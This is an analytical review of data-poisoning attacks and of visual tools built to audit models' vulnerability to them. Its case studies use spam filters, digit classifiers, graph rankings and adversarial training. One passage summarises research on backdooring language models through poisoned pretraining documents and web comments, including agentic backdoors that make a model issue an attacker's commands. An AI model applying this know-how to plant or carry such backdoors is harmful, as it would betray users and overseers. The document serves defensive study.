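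Simulations that assume white-box knowledge make attacks look easier than they would be for most attackers. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* reports 1,717 simulated StingRay attacks on an Android malware detector, with a limit of 425 inserted apps, or 0.5 percent of the training set. Half succeeded when the attacker knew everything. When the attacker knew only 20 or 60 percent of the features, at most 12 percent succeeded, although more than three quarters had worked on the attacker's own substitute model. An attacker who knew everything but could alter only the features in an app's manifest file, about 40 percent of the total, succeeded 32 percent of the time.

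The attacker must also get each inserted record labelled as intended. The midpoint between an image of a 6 and an image of an 8 looks like a double exposure, so a human labeller might reject it. For the Android attack, the researchers built real apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. VirusTotal flagged 11 percent of the apps built from ones it still considered harmless as malicious.

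Ma and colleagues' tool does not simulate defences, which they list as future work. A defence could make an attack harder or stop it, but the 2018 results suggest that analysts shouldn't assume it will. The 2018 researchers tested a defence that discards any training record that noticeably lowers overall performance. It caught none of StingRay's records in the malware detector because each did little damage alone, which is another case of masking. A variant that looks for records that harm one known misclassified target corrected 15 percent of the attacks. On a system that predicts organisations' data breaches, a defence based on voting among models trained on different time periods corrected 55 percent of the attacks but lowered overall performance somewhat.

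### The cost of attacking everything

Ma and colleagues took about 15 minutes to compute the MCSA for 400 records. For every target, the tool retrains the model after each insertion. With 4,000 records, there would be ten times as many targets and each retraining would take roughly ten times as long, so the computation would take about 25 hours. If each target also needed ten times as many insertions, it would take more than ten days. Neural networks take far longer to train than the logistic regression used here.

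Ma and colleagues suggest three remedies. The tool could attack only a sample of records, drawn more heavily from regions that seem vulnerable. It could stop an attack at a maximum cost and mark it as a failure. It could also compute progressively, showing coarse results early and adding detail where the analyst requests it. If the analyst only needs the colours, a cap at 20 percent would lose nothing, because every record above it is green. Sampling is riskier because a targeted attack needs only one vulnerable record, and the sample may miss it.

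Predicting which attacks will succeed takes less computation than running them. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested this on neural networks that classify small photographs. Their attacker slightly alters 1 percent of the training images but not their labels. They first ran 900 attacks, eight times each, on 100 images of planes. The average success rate was 79 percent, but 59 percent of the attacks succeeded in every trial and 17 percent succeeded in fewer than 40 percent of trials.

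To predict the difference, they trained the model 100 times on clean data and recorded how often it classified each test image correctly across every pass through the data, not just the last. Attacks succeeded 47 percent of the time on planes the model nearly always got right, compared with 94 percent on those it most often got wrong. Confidence at the end of training was a poor guide. In another comparison, two groups of planes both had an average confidence above 0.99, yet attacks succeeded 47 percent of the time on one and 90 percent on the other, and the group that was easier to attack had slightly higher confidence.

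The 100 training runs provide scores for every test image at once, whereas the main experiment needed 72,000 attacks to cover 1,000 images. But the measure separates extreme cases better than ordinary ones. Among 200 randomly chosen plane images, its correlation with attack success was −0.14 for one attack algorithm and −0.51 for another. Its predictions were also inconsistent on a harder dataset with 200 classes, which Xu and colleagues attribute to models that had not learned the training data well.

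They also propose a poisoning distance, which measures how far the model, rather than the record, must move. It is the size of the smallest single gradient step in the model's parameters that puts the target in the desired class. This distance can differ across the nine possible wrong classes for each image in their data. For birds, average attack success was 60 percent towards the hardest wrong class and 84 percent towards the easiest. Ma and colleagues' framework covers only two classes, as *Panda or not Panda?* (2023), a paper on visualisation for teaching novices about attacks, points out.

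Xu and colleagues use the model from this step to compute a lower limit on the poisoning rate. This would complement the MCSA, which gives an upper limit, but it applies only to reaching that particular model. An attacker may be able to flip the target at a lower rate with a different model. The limit also ranked some classes wrongly. For dogs, it was higher for the easiest wrong class than for the hardest.

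### When a percentage is the wrong unit

Risk bands based on percentages make sense if the number of insertions an attack needs grows in proportion to the amount of clean data. This roughly holds for the one-feature filter, where raising the number of legitimate emails from three to 30 raised the insertions needed from four to at least 21. Research on large language models shows that it does not hold for every attack.

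Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The backdoor was about as strong in the largest models as in the smallest, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

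The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Ma and colleagues' 5 percent threshold is about 30,000 times higher. If an analyst applied their colour bands to this attack, every model would fall far inside the red band, and an attack that needed 100 times as many documents would also be red.

The result does not imply that 250 insertions will flip any chosen prediction. The backdoor works only if the attacker can put the trigger into a later input, and ordinary training text contains almost no examples of the trigger to counteract the poison. In a spam filter, by contrast, legitimate training records near a target email help hold the boundary in place. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and they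 leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model Souly and colleagues tested was much smaller than frontier models.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later partly answered the question about post-training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to issue commands on a user's computer. The backdoor remained after this training. In the largest model, one type of trigger produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of prompts, and another type did so on 10.5 percent. Those results used a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, or about 100 million tokens, compared with 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents. At 0.0005 percent, or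 about 500,000 tokens, the attack still worked some of the time.

An attack's success can depend on the number of poisoned examples, their percentage of the dataset, or both. Souly and colleagues found that the number also determined success when they poisoned fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. But *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a different fine-tuning attack in which success followed the percentage, with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 having the same effect as 4,000 out of 10,000. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), both quantities mattered. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect unless clean data was mixed in. With 100,000 clean examples, the attack worked with 500 poisoned examples but not with 400.

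A tool can show both the count and the percentage and let the analyst set the thresholds. In the spam case study, the attack that did the most damage to the filter took 51 emails, or 12.75 percent of the 400-email training set, which is coded yellow. A spammer can easily send 51 emails, but getting them into the training set is harder and depends on how the owner selects mail for retraining.

The same obstacle exists on the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text planted in website comments has a 0.13 percent chance of reaching a language model's final training set. At that rate, an attacker would have to alter about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data, which the paper considers feasible with automated commenting. The MCSA counts only the records that reach the training set, so it doesn't measure how many pages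 an attacker must alter.

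## Before-and-after views of records, features and neighbourhoods

The minimum cost for a successful attack (MCSA) measures how many insertions an attack needs, but not what else the attack changes. When an analyst using Ma and colleagues' tool clicks a record in the vulnerability table and chooses an attack algorithm, a page opens that compares the victim model with the poisoned model. It contains a performance chart, a scatterplot, a table of records, a list of features and a network called the local impact view. Every view uses red for one class and blue for the other, and darker shades mark the inserted records.

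### The performance chart, scatterplot and record table

The performance chart has eight axes arranged in a circle and one line for each model. Four axes carry counts, which for a spam filter are the spam emails it catches (true positives) and misses (false negatives), and the legitimate emails it delivers (true negatives) and junks (false positives). The other four carry accuracy and three further scores:

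- Recall is the share of all spam that the filter catches.
- F1 combines recall with precision, the share of junked emails that really are spam.
- ROC-AUC is the probability that the filter gives a random spam email a higher score than a random legitimate one.

A targeted attack that flips only its target barely changes these figures, so the two lines should almost coincide.

The scatterplot uses t-SNE, which tends to place records with similar features close together on a plane. The tool runs t-SNE on the poisoned training set, gives the inserted records a coloured border, and puts stripes on records whose predicted class changed. Both models share this layout, so only the stripes show that a prediction changed. The layout depends only on the features and does not show either model's decision boundary. A model may easily separate two classes that overlap on the screen, and *t-SNE Exaggerates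 Clusters, Provably* (2025) shows that t-SNE can also produce clear clusters from data that have almost none.

The record table shows how each record moved relative to the decision boundary. Each row has a vertical line representing the boundary and two circles, one for the victim model and one for the poisoned model. The side a circle is on shows the predicted class, and its distance from the line is proportional to the record's decision boundary distance (DBD). An arrow runs from the victim model's circle to the poisoned model's circle, so a long arrow across the line means that a record once far from the boundary has changed predicted class. The length of a line attached to each circle shows the predicted probability. The tool estimates both distances from random directions, so a very short arrow may be due to sampling error.

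### The feature list

Each row of the feature list describes one feature. Bars show the distribution of its values in the two original classes and the inserted records. Other columns give the feature's importance and rank in each model, and the difference between them.

A feature's importance is its weight in a linear model and its Gini importance in a model built from decision trees. Gini importance measures how well the feature separates the classes when a tree splits the records on it. The Gini impurity of a group is the chance that two records drawn from it at random, with replacement, have different labels. Suppose a tree splits ten emails, half of them spam, by how often they use "free". One group contains four spam emails, and the other contains one spam and five legitimate emails. The impurity is 0.5 before the split. Afterwards it is 0 in the first group and 0.28 in the second, an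 average of 0.17 weighted by group size, so the split reduces the impurity by 0.33. The Gini importance of "free" is the sum of the reductions from every split on it in the tree, with each reduction weighted by the number of records split.

A weight has a sign, so an analyst can see whether poisoning turned a word from evidence of spam into evidence of legitimate mail. Gini importance has no sign, so it can't show this. Rank changes can mislead with either measure. If many of the 57 features have nearly equal importance, a tiny change in one can move it many places in the ranking.

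### The local impact view

Ma and colleagues designed the local impact view to show what an attack does to the region around the target. The view is a k-nearest-neighbour graph, which links each record to the k records closest to it in feature space. To keep the graph readable, the tool starts with only the target, the inserted records and the "innocent" records, which are other original records whose predictions flipped as a side effect. It then adds the k nearest neighbours of each of these records.

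The layout algorithm places linked records near each other, so a record's position on the screen does not correspond to any feature. If the graph has separate pieces, the tool joins the closest records of two pieces with a dashed line. These records may not be among each other's k nearest neighbours.

The target and each innocent record appear as a circle inside two rings. The circle's colour shows the predicted class, with stripes if the prediction flipped, and its size shows the probability under the poisoned model. The inner ring shows the mix of classes among the record's k nearest neighbours before the attack. The outer ring shows the mix among its k nearest neighbours after the attack, with an extra segment for inserted records.

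The one-feature filter from the simulated attacks shows how to read the rings. It had legitimate emails at 0, 1 and 2 and spam at 6, 9 and 12, and the target was the spam at 6. With k set to 3, the target's original neighbours are the spam at 9 and the legitimate emails at 2 and 1, so the inner ring is one-third spam. After Binary-Search inserted emails at 4, 5, 5.5 and 5.75, the three nearest neighbours are those at 5.75, 5.5 and 5, so the outer ring is all poison.

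### Relative impact

The rings show which records are close to the target but not how much they affect its prediction. The links carry that information when the analyst switches on relative impact, a leave-one-out measure. To find the impact of a neighbour on a record, the tool takes these steps:

1. Note the record's predicted probability under the poisoned model.
2. Remove the neighbour from the poisoned training set and retrain with the same settings.
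3. Note the record's new probability.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two probabilities.

A thicker link means a larger impact. Each link has the neighbour's colour, and its shading shows the direction, from the neighbour to the record it affects. Each inserted record is also shaded by the sum of its impacts, so a neighbour of many records can look important even if it affects each only slightly.

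Relative impact is computed by actually retraining the model, so it avoids the errors of influence functions. But it takes the absolute value of the change and so loses the sign, which Hammoudeh and Lowd keep in their definition of leave-one-out influence. Suppose a spam email gets past the poisoned filter with a spam probability of 0.45. Removing a planted neighbour raises the probability to 0.52, and removing a genuine spam neighbour lowers it to 0.38. Both neighbours have an impact of 0.07 and get equally thick links, although the planted email caused the flip and the genuine spam worked against it. An analyst can't reliably infer the direction from a neighbour's colour, because a record can harm the prediction for another record of its own class, as Koh and Liang found with handwritten digits.

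Ma and colleagues do not specify whether the probability belongs to a fixed class or to whichever class the model predicts. If it belongs to the predicted class, the planted email looks less important than the genuine one. Removing the planted email changes the prediction from "legitimate" (probability 0.55) to "spam" (0.52), yet its impact is only 0.03. Keeping the sign and always using the same class would solve both problems.

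Masking, in which similar records hide one another's effect, is harder to fix. Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026), in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, illustrate this with eight training records in clusters of three, two, two and one. Removing any whole cluster makes the model misclassify the test records there, but leave-one-out gives a non-zero value only to the record alone in its cluster. A spammer who inserts many near-copies of one email can therefore flip the target's classification even though each copy is drawn with a thin link and a faint colour.

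The view also computes impacts only between neighbours, so a distant record that strongly affects the target gets no link to it.

### The digit case

For their first case study, Ma and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 200 sixes and 200 eights from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They set k to 7. The analyst picked record 152, an eight, because it had the highest MCSA for StingRay. That MCSA was 3.5 percent of the training set, which was still in the high-risk band.

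The two lines on the performance chart overlapped. In the scatterplot, the sixes and eights formed separate clusters, and the inserted records extended from the border between them into the eights, reaching record 152. No untargeted records changed predicted class. In the local impact view, the inserted records formed a path between record 152 and two genuine sixes.

Ma and colleagues' domain expert attributed the vulnerability to sparse data, since no other images lay along that path. The suggested remedies were to add images with verified labels or use fewer features. The explanation is plausible because 784 pixel weights fitted to 400 training records can be adjusted in many ways that change the model's answer for one image without changing the others.

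The case study doesn't test this explanation, however. Because StingRay keeps the copies closest to its target, it would tend to create such a path wherever it succeeded. Record 152 was the hardest record to flip, and the analyst did not check whether the easier ones lay in even sparser regions. MNIST has about 6,000 images of each digit, so the attack could be repeated with a larger training set to see whether extra data makes the attack harder.

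After the attack, record 152 was very close to the boundary and its predicted probability was low. The expert concluded that the flip was unstable and that later changes to the data might reverse it. An unstable flip is to be expected with any target, because the algorithm stops as soon as the prediction flips. The expert suggested that an attacker could make the flip more stable by inserting duplicates near the target. The duplicates would mask one another, so the attack would become stronger while each inserted record's relative impact fell.

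### The spam case

The second case study used a logistic regression trained on the 400 emails (243 legitimate and 157 spam), with k again set to 7. The analyst sorted the vulnerability table by the change in recall after each simulated attack. Recall fell most, by 0.09, in the Binary-Search attack on record 40, which took 51 insertions. After this attack, the model missed 30 of the 157 spam emails, up from 16.

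The caught and missed emails total 157, the number of spam emails in the training set, so these figures describe the filter's performance on its own training data. Recall on new mail, which matters more to the filter's owner, could fall by more or less than 0.09.

The analyst also considered record 80. Attacking it took 29 insertions and lowered recall by 0.07. Ma and colleagues do not give the number of extra missed emails, but a drop of 0.07 across 157 emails is about 11.

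| Record attacked | Insertions | Poisoning rate | Fall in recall | Extra spam missed | Extra spam missed per 10 insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 51 | 12.75% | 0.09 | 14 | 2.7 |
| 80 | 29 | 7.25% | 0.07 | 11 | 3.8 |

Attacking record 80 does about 38 percent more harm per insertion than attacking record 40, which takes 22 more insertions and makes the filter miss only three more spam emails. A spammer who can get only 30 emails into the training set would choose record 80, while one who can insert 60 might choose record 40 for its larger total effect. Sorting the table by recall alone puts record 40 first regardless of how many emails the spammer can insert.

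Binary-Search chooses its insertions to flip one target, and the other missed emails are a side effect. An attack designed to lower recall might do more harm by inserting the same number of emails, so neither figure is an upper limit on the damage a spammer could do.

Ma and colleagues report that more than 20 innocent emails flipped from spam to non-spam, which is more than the 14 extra spam emails the filter missed. If no emails flipped the other way, the other flipped emails must be legitimate ones that the original filter had wrongly marked as spam. The attack would then have corrected those errors while letting more spam through. An analyst can check this against the false positives on the performance chart.

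In the scatterplot, spam, legitimate mail and poison overlapped heavily, and Ma and colleagues took this as a sign that innocent records were likely to flip. But the original filter caught 141 of the 157 spam emails, so the two classes were much easier to separate in 57 dimensions than they appear in the two-dimensional plot. The record table gives better evidence, because it shows that most of the emails that flipped had been close to the victim model's boundary, where a small shift was enough to change their class.

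#### What the neighbourhood of record 40 shows

The outer ring of record 40 consisted entirely of poison, and Ma and colleagues inferred that the target must be completely surrounded for the attack to succeed. One successful attack cannot establish this. Binary-Search keeps halving the distance to the target, so its later insertions usually become the nearest neighbours. The one-feature filter is a counterexample. A single email at 11.5, labelled "legitimate", would move the boundary to 6.31 and flip the target at 6, but it would not be among the target's three nearest neighbours, so the outer ring would contain no poison. Logistic regression doesn't use neighbours to classify an email, so inserted records affect the target only by changing the weights and the constant.

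Five of the inserted emails were darker than the others, meaning they had higher relative impacts. The expert noticed that inserted records close to the target had less certain predictions and seemed essential to the flip. An attacker might therefore save money by leaving out some of the distant ones, but low individual impacts do not prove that the attacker can leave out all of them. In the one-feature filter, removing only the inserted email at 4 leaves the boundary at 6.10, and removing only the one at 5 leaves it at 6.02. The target at 6 stays flipped in both cases, but removing both emails moves the boundary back to 5.93, and the attack fails.

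Those five emails may have mattered because they were close to the boundary rather than because they were close to the target. The attack ends with the target just across the boundary, so an inserted record near the target is usually near the boundary too. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) analyses models with roughly as many features as training records. It finds that in logistic regression, removing a record changes the parameters less, on average, the further the record is from the boundary. Records at the same distance still vary widely in their effect, and those that the model misclassifies have the most. The mathematical result assumes Gaussian data and measures changes in the whole model, so it may not apply to one email's prediction. To separate the two explanations, an analyst could compare inserted records that are equally close to the boundary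 but at different distances from the target.

The expert also pointed out that a spammer could carry out several low-effort attacks in succession, known as a boiling-frog attack, and recommended monitoring how the owner selects training emails. The case study did not simulate such a series. Attacking both records 40 and 80 might do less harm than the sum of the harm from each attack alone, because both attacks may flip the classification of some of the same emails.

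### Why a wide spread is not a cause

In the feature list, the inserted emails' values varied widely for some words, including "will" and "email". Ma and colleagues took this as a sign that record 40 differed greatly from the legitimate emails on those words, and that an attacker could exploit these differences when writing the poison.

Binary-Search produces such a spread on any feature where the target and its neighbours differ. If a word makes up 4 percent of the target and is absent from a neighbour, the first inserted email has a value of 2 percent, and later ones may have 3 and 3.5 percent. The values would spread the same way even if the word had zero weight in both models and did nothing to flip the target.

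The spread should also be compared with a baseline. *SPAM E-mail Database* (Hopkins, Reeber and colleagues, 1999), the documentation for the full collection of 4,601 emails, gives the average and standard deviation of every feature. The word "email" makes up 0.18 percent of an average message, with a standard deviation of 0.53 percentage points, almost three times the average. This word's frequency therefore already varies a great deal among ordinary emails.

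For a linear model, the weights show which features account for the change in the target's score:

change in score = sum over features of (new weight − old weight) × target's value + change in the constant

Suppose a rule gives the score 2F − M − 1, where F and M are the percentages of "free" and "meeting", and poisoning changes it to 1.2F − 0.5M − 1.4. The score of a target with F = 1 and M = 0 falls from 1 to −0.2. The lower weight on "free" accounts for 0.8 of the fall and the constant for 0.4. The weight on "meeting" has halved, but this change contributes nothing because the target does not contain the word. An analyst who looked only at changes in weight or rank could blame the wrong feature.

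This calculation explains the change in the score, but not which features of the inserted emails changed the weights. To find out, an analyst would have to repeat the attack while holding one word at its usual level in the inserted emails. If the target no longer flips, or flips only after many more insertions, the variation in that word mattered to the attack.

Feature scale also affects the spam case. Hopkins and colleagues list 48 word percentages, six character percentages and three features based on runs of capital letters. One of the last three is the total number of capital letters, which has an average of 283 and a standard deviation of 606. Ma and colleagues do not mention rescaling. Without rescaling, differences in the number of capitals would outweigh nearly all differences in vocabulary when the tool calculates distances. Emails would then be neighbours mainly because they had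 similar numbers of capitals, which would affect the choice of poison, the scatterplot and the local impact view.

The vulnerable words may also be specific to these emails. The legitimate mail came from work and personal files at Hewlett-Packard, and Hopkins and colleagues note that "george" and the area code "650" are therefore signs of legitimate mail. They advise anyone building a general filter to hide such clues from it or collect mail from many more sources.

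### How much fits on the screen

Ma and colleagues report that circles in the scatterplot may overlap when there are more than about 1,000 training records. Analysts can zoom in, and the researchers also suggest sampling the records, merging dense areas or hiding points far from the target. Hiding distant points can remove flipped innocent records from view, because innocent records can flip anywhere along the boundary.

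The local impact view supports up to 100 nodes. The attack on record 40 involves at least 73 records, made up of 51 inserted emails, the target and at least 21 innocent emails, which leaves room for at most 27 ordinary neighbours. With k at 7, 73 records have 511 links to their neighbours, or at least 256 if the tool draws a single line between mutual neighbours. A graph of 100 nodes would therefore have between 2.6 and 5.1 links per node.

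People may struggle to follow paths through graphs of this size. In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 22 people with a background in computer science to find the shortest path between two highlighted nodes. They failed in more than half of the trials when graphs had at least 50 nodes and six links per node, or more than 100 nodes and two links per node. The task resembles tracing the path from the genuine sixes to record 152, but the study used static diagrams. Ma and colleagues' tool highlights a record's links when the analyst clicks on it, can hide whole types of node, and draws plain grey links until the analyst asks for impacts.

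For larger graphs, Ma and colleagues suggest grouping similar records into clusters that the analyst can open. Clustering could also help with masking if the tool measured the effect of removing a whole cluster, but not if it only added up the impacts of the individual records.

### Two cases run by the tool's own team

A domain scientist who collaborated with Ma and colleagues developed both case studies, and a co-author who is an expert in adversarial machine learning had helped define the tasks that the tool supports. The cases therefore show what people who know the tool well can do with it. The simulated attacks are evidence in themselves, because anyone can repeat them with the same data and settings and check the number of insertions and the fall in recall. The explanations based on the views, such as sparse data or poisoned records that the attack did not need, are hypotheses that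 need further experiments.

Case studies are a common way to evaluate visual analytics systems. Zhang (2026), in *Complex Cognition*, examined 230 papers on such systems from 2007 to 2021 and found that about 48 percent used case studies and less than 7 percent used experiments. *In Defence of Visual Analytics Systems* (2022) found that some papers also use the term "case study" for a usage scenario, which describes how a hypothetical user could work with a system. Ma and colleagues call their digit case a toy example for demonstrating the tool's features, and their account of it is close to such a scenario.

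Neither case included a comparison of the linked views with a simpler tool. The analyst found records 152 and 40 by sorting columns of numbers, and could have done the same in a spreadsheet of the simulation results.

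## Case reports, interviews and user studies of visual tools

An analyst can sort simulated attack results in a spreadsheet, so a visual tool is worth its extra complexity only if people do better with it. Ma and colleagues raised this in a group interview of about an hour and a half with four experts in adversarial machine learning, one of whom was their own collaborator. The researchers explained each view, walked through the digit and spam cases, and let the experts explore the same two datasets freely. They then collected free-form answers to six questions, including what the experts could find with the tool that would be hard to find without visualisation.

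The experts liked the tool. One preferred the circles and arrows in the record table to a plain table of numbers because they show at a glance how a record's distance from the boundary changes. Another praised the two rings in the local impact view and thought the links between records would help trace the cause of a flipped prediction. A third expected the tool to speed up the diagnosis of new attack algorithms and asked for an easier way to swap algorithms in and out. However, in the reported answers, no expert named a vulnerable record or a cause that they had found while exploring alone.

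The collaborator said the team often had to re-explain the symbols and functions during the first hour. That left the experts roughly half an hour to use the tool without help. Most analysts would not need such help with a spreadsheet. The experts found the tool useful once they knew it, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that newcomers may face a long learning curve.

Agreement among four people is also weak evidence. Even if half of all experts would find the tool no better than a spreadsheet, four experts chosen at random would all approve of it one time in 16. These four were not chosen at random, and they gave their opinions in a group that included a project member.

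### Removing one node at a time

Three of the same researchers took a similar approach to rankings in *Auditing the Sensitivity of Graph-based Ranking with Visual Analytics* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2020), which presents a tool for algorithms that rank the nodes of a network, such as web pages joined by links. These algorithms have no labelled training records, but their output depends on every node in the data. An attacker who can get a page deleted, or hidden through a shadow ban, may change the rank of many others.

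PageRank, the best-known of these algorithms, gives a page a high score if pages with high scores link to it:

r = cAr + (1 − c)t

Here r is the list of scores, A describes how each page shares its score among the pages it links to, and t gives every page the same small starting amount. The constant c is usually 0.85. The algorithm repeats the calculation until the scores settle, so a deletion can affect pages several links away.

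The tool removes each node in turn, reruns the ranking and adds up how many positions the other nodes move, a total Xie and colleagues call the node's sensitivity index. This leave-one-out test measures changes in every other node's position instead of in one record's prediction. The tool also splits the index by group and into rises and falls, so an analyst can see whether removing a node hurts one group more than another.

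Part of this index does not depend on the network. Suppose five pages rank A, B, C, D, E, and deleting B changes the order to A, D, C, E.

| Page | Position before | Position after | Change the tool counts | Change once the gap is closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 4 | 2 | +2 | +1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | +1 | 0 |

The tool counts three positions of movement, all upwards. It counts page E as rising, although E is still last, and C as unchanged, although D has overtaken it. Closing the gap that B left before comparing the two lists would correct both errors. In general, when a node at position p of n disappears, the total of the rises exceeds the total of the falls by n − p. Deleting the top node of 734 therefore produces a surplus of 733 positions, even if the other nodes stay in the same order. This surplus is one reason to expect what Xie and colleagues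 found in their Facebook data, where the nodes with the highest index were also the highest-ranked.

#### Three networks

The Facebook case covered 734 people and 74,254 links. User 136 stood out for ranking only 312th while having the fourth-highest sensitivity index. Deleting that user changed the ranks of 644 others, moving 482 up and 162 down. Many of the rises may mean little, since the deletion would automatically lift the 422 people below user 136 by one position each. The falls are more informative, and they were larger than the rises. A network view showed that the biggest changes were among the user's direct neighbours. The analyst also compared the two genders in the data and found no sign that the deletion affected one more than the other.

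Linked views were more useful in the second case, a network of 464 Reddit communities. The researchers skipped general sports communities and chose r/CalgaryFlames, which follows one ice hockey team and ranked 22nd. Deleting it moved 395 communities up and 31 down. Most of the large falls were among other sports communities, including r/coloradoavalanche, which dropped 81 positions. But the number of sports communities in the top 50 rose from 24 to 26 (48 to 52 percent). The deleted community was one of the original 24, so at least three others entered the top 50. The falls occurred mainly around position 255, too low to affect the top 50. An analyst would therefore reach opposite conclusions about the deletion's effect on sports communities depending on whether they saw only the falls or only the top 50. The sensitivity index hides this difference because it adds all the changes together.

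In the third case, the researchers acted as an attacker who wanted to change a ranking of political blogs without attracting attention. The data came from before the 2004 US presidential election and contained 397 blogs with 12,365 links. The ranking algorithm was HITS, which gives each page two scores, one based on the pages that link to it and the other on the pages it links to.

The researchers assumed that readers would notice changes at the top, so they required that none of the first five blogs fall in the ranking. The tool filtered out the deletions that broke this rule. The second blog on the remaining list was liberaloasis.com, a liberal blog outside the top ten. Deleting it moved 232 blogs up, by at most 16 positions, and 136 down, by at most 30. Most of the movement was between positions 50 and 150. The number of liberal blogs in the top 100 fell from 82 to 77.

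Filtering by what an attacker must avoid brings the index closer to measuring exploitability, because a deletion with the largest total effect may be useless to an attacker if everybody notices it. But the example needs a baseline. If liberaloasis.com was itself in the top 100, its deletion accounts for one of the five lost places. Other deletions might also shift the balance just as much. The tool has already computed the effect of every deletion, so it could show how unusual a loss of five is.

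Rerunning the ranking for every node took two and a half minutes for Reddit, three minutes for the blogs and over 25 minutes for Facebook. To limit this time, the researchers reduced the networks and dropped every blog with fewer than 30 links. They warn that the ranking and the sensitivities may differ in the full data, so an attacker who deleted liberaloasis.com from the full network might see a different effect.

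#### A second group interview

Xie and colleagues interviewed four experts in graph mining, again including a collaborator, for about 90 minutes. The experts watched a demonstration of all three cases before exploring the data. One liked the rules for excluding deletions because he preferred to filter in repeated rounds. Another found most views easy to understand after learning what the system could do. The experts also pointed out that the tool handles only deletions, although an attacker may find it easier to add a page or a link. They added that the network view becomes crowded when a deletion affects many nodes.

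The researchers asked the experts how they would do the same tasks with conventional methods, but the reported comments contain no comparison. The criticisms are probably more reliable than the praise, since people rarely invent faults to please an interviewer. The experts pointed out attacks that the tool leaves out, but their criticisms don't show how often an analyst using it would pick the right node.

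### Following images through adversarial training

Adversarial training is the standard defence against evasion attacks. Throughout training, the developer repeatedly alters training images so that the current model misclassifies them, then trains the model on them with their correct labels. In *ATVis*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a tool that tracks what happens to individual images during this process.

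Adversarial training solves two problems, one inside the other:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with the size of δ at most ε

The inner problem is to find the change δ to image x that raises the model's loss most, within a limit ε. The outer problem is to adjust the model's parameters θ to reduce that loss. The usual method for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, it moves every feature by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls back any feature that has gone past the limit.

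Under the two-word spam rule, 2F − M − 1, an email with F = 1 and M = 0 scores 1. With a step size of 0.1, each PGD step lowers F by 0.1 and raises M by 0.1, which cuts the score by 0.3. After three steps the score is 0.1, and after four it is −0.2, so the filter delivers the email. If each feature could change by at most 0.3, PGD could not complete the fourth step and the filter would still junk the email. The filter is therefore robust for this email at a limit of 0.3 per feature but not at 0.4.

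ATVis measures an image's resistance to attack by the number of PGD steps needed to change the model's prediction and by the image's margin, which is its distance to the decision boundary. The tool plots both measures across training for one model trained normally and one trained adversarially. It also has an accuracy chart, a t-SNE scatterplot for each epoch, and a circular diagram of the boundary that shows a chosen image with its ten nearest neighbours from the same class and ten from other classes.

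The designers considered drawing the boundary as a straight line, much as Ma and colleagues did in their record table, but chose a ring because the boundaries of neural networks are complex and curved. Like the line, the ring shows which side of the boundary a record is on and how far away it is, but not the boundary's actual shape.

#### The frog and its neighbour

Two experts who had helped define the tool's requirements carried out its two case studies. They used CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as cats and frogs. The first expert wanted to know why adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The accuracy chart showed that attacks on the normally trained model almost always succeeded, and that adversarial training improved resistance but reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

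Accuracy jumped at the 100th training pass. The expert opened the scatterplot for that pass, zoomed in on a region where classes overlapped, and picked an image of a frog. An attack at that pass made the normal model classify the image as a horse and the adversarially trained model classify it as a cat. Over the following passes the image moved away from the decision boundary, and after pass 119 the attack no longer worked on it.

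Between passes 100 and 103, a neighbouring image instead approached the boundary. It then crossed it, so the model misclassified the image even without an attack. The image moved back and forth across the boundary during adversarial training but not during normal training. The expert suggested that the model had pushed the boundary past this image while pushing it away from others nearby.

The explanation for the observed crossing is a guess based on one neighbourhood. Zhu and colleagues choose neighbours by raw pixel distance, so two photographs may count as close because their backgrounds are similar, even though a neural network may treat them quite differently. Developers also commonly reduce the step size partway through training, which can make accuracy jump suddenly without any interaction between neighbours. To test the explanation, someone could retrain the model without altering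 the frog's neighbours and see whether the misclassified image stays on the correct side.

#### Cats that the model keeps getting wrong

The second expert sorted images by the number of PGD steps needed to make the model misclassify them. A count of zero means that the model is wrong before any attack, and many of the images that stayed at zero throughout training were cats. One cat image was so poor that even a person would struggle to recognise it. The model also misclassified many of its nearest neighbours from the same class throughout training.

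Among those neighbours, the expert found a clear picture of a cat that the normal model had almost always classified correctly but the adversarially trained model got wrong. This comparison is useful for security because it identifies a record for which the defence made the result worse, and an average would hide that. Anyone can check the finding by running both models on the image.

The expert then found another misclassified cat among that image's neighbours, and concluded that such images cluster together and harm each other's predictions. This way of searching could create that impression. If the model misclassified 40 percent of cats at random, a cat's ten nearest cat neighbours would include four errors on average, so the expert could still move from one error to the next. A fair test would compare the number of errors near misclassified cats with the number near correctly classified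 ones.

Clustering would not prove harm either, because the images might all be difficult for the same reason. The expert recommended giving them different weights in training and adding better cat pictures to the data. The developer could test whether the images cause harm by making either change, retraining the model and checking whether the neighbours improved.

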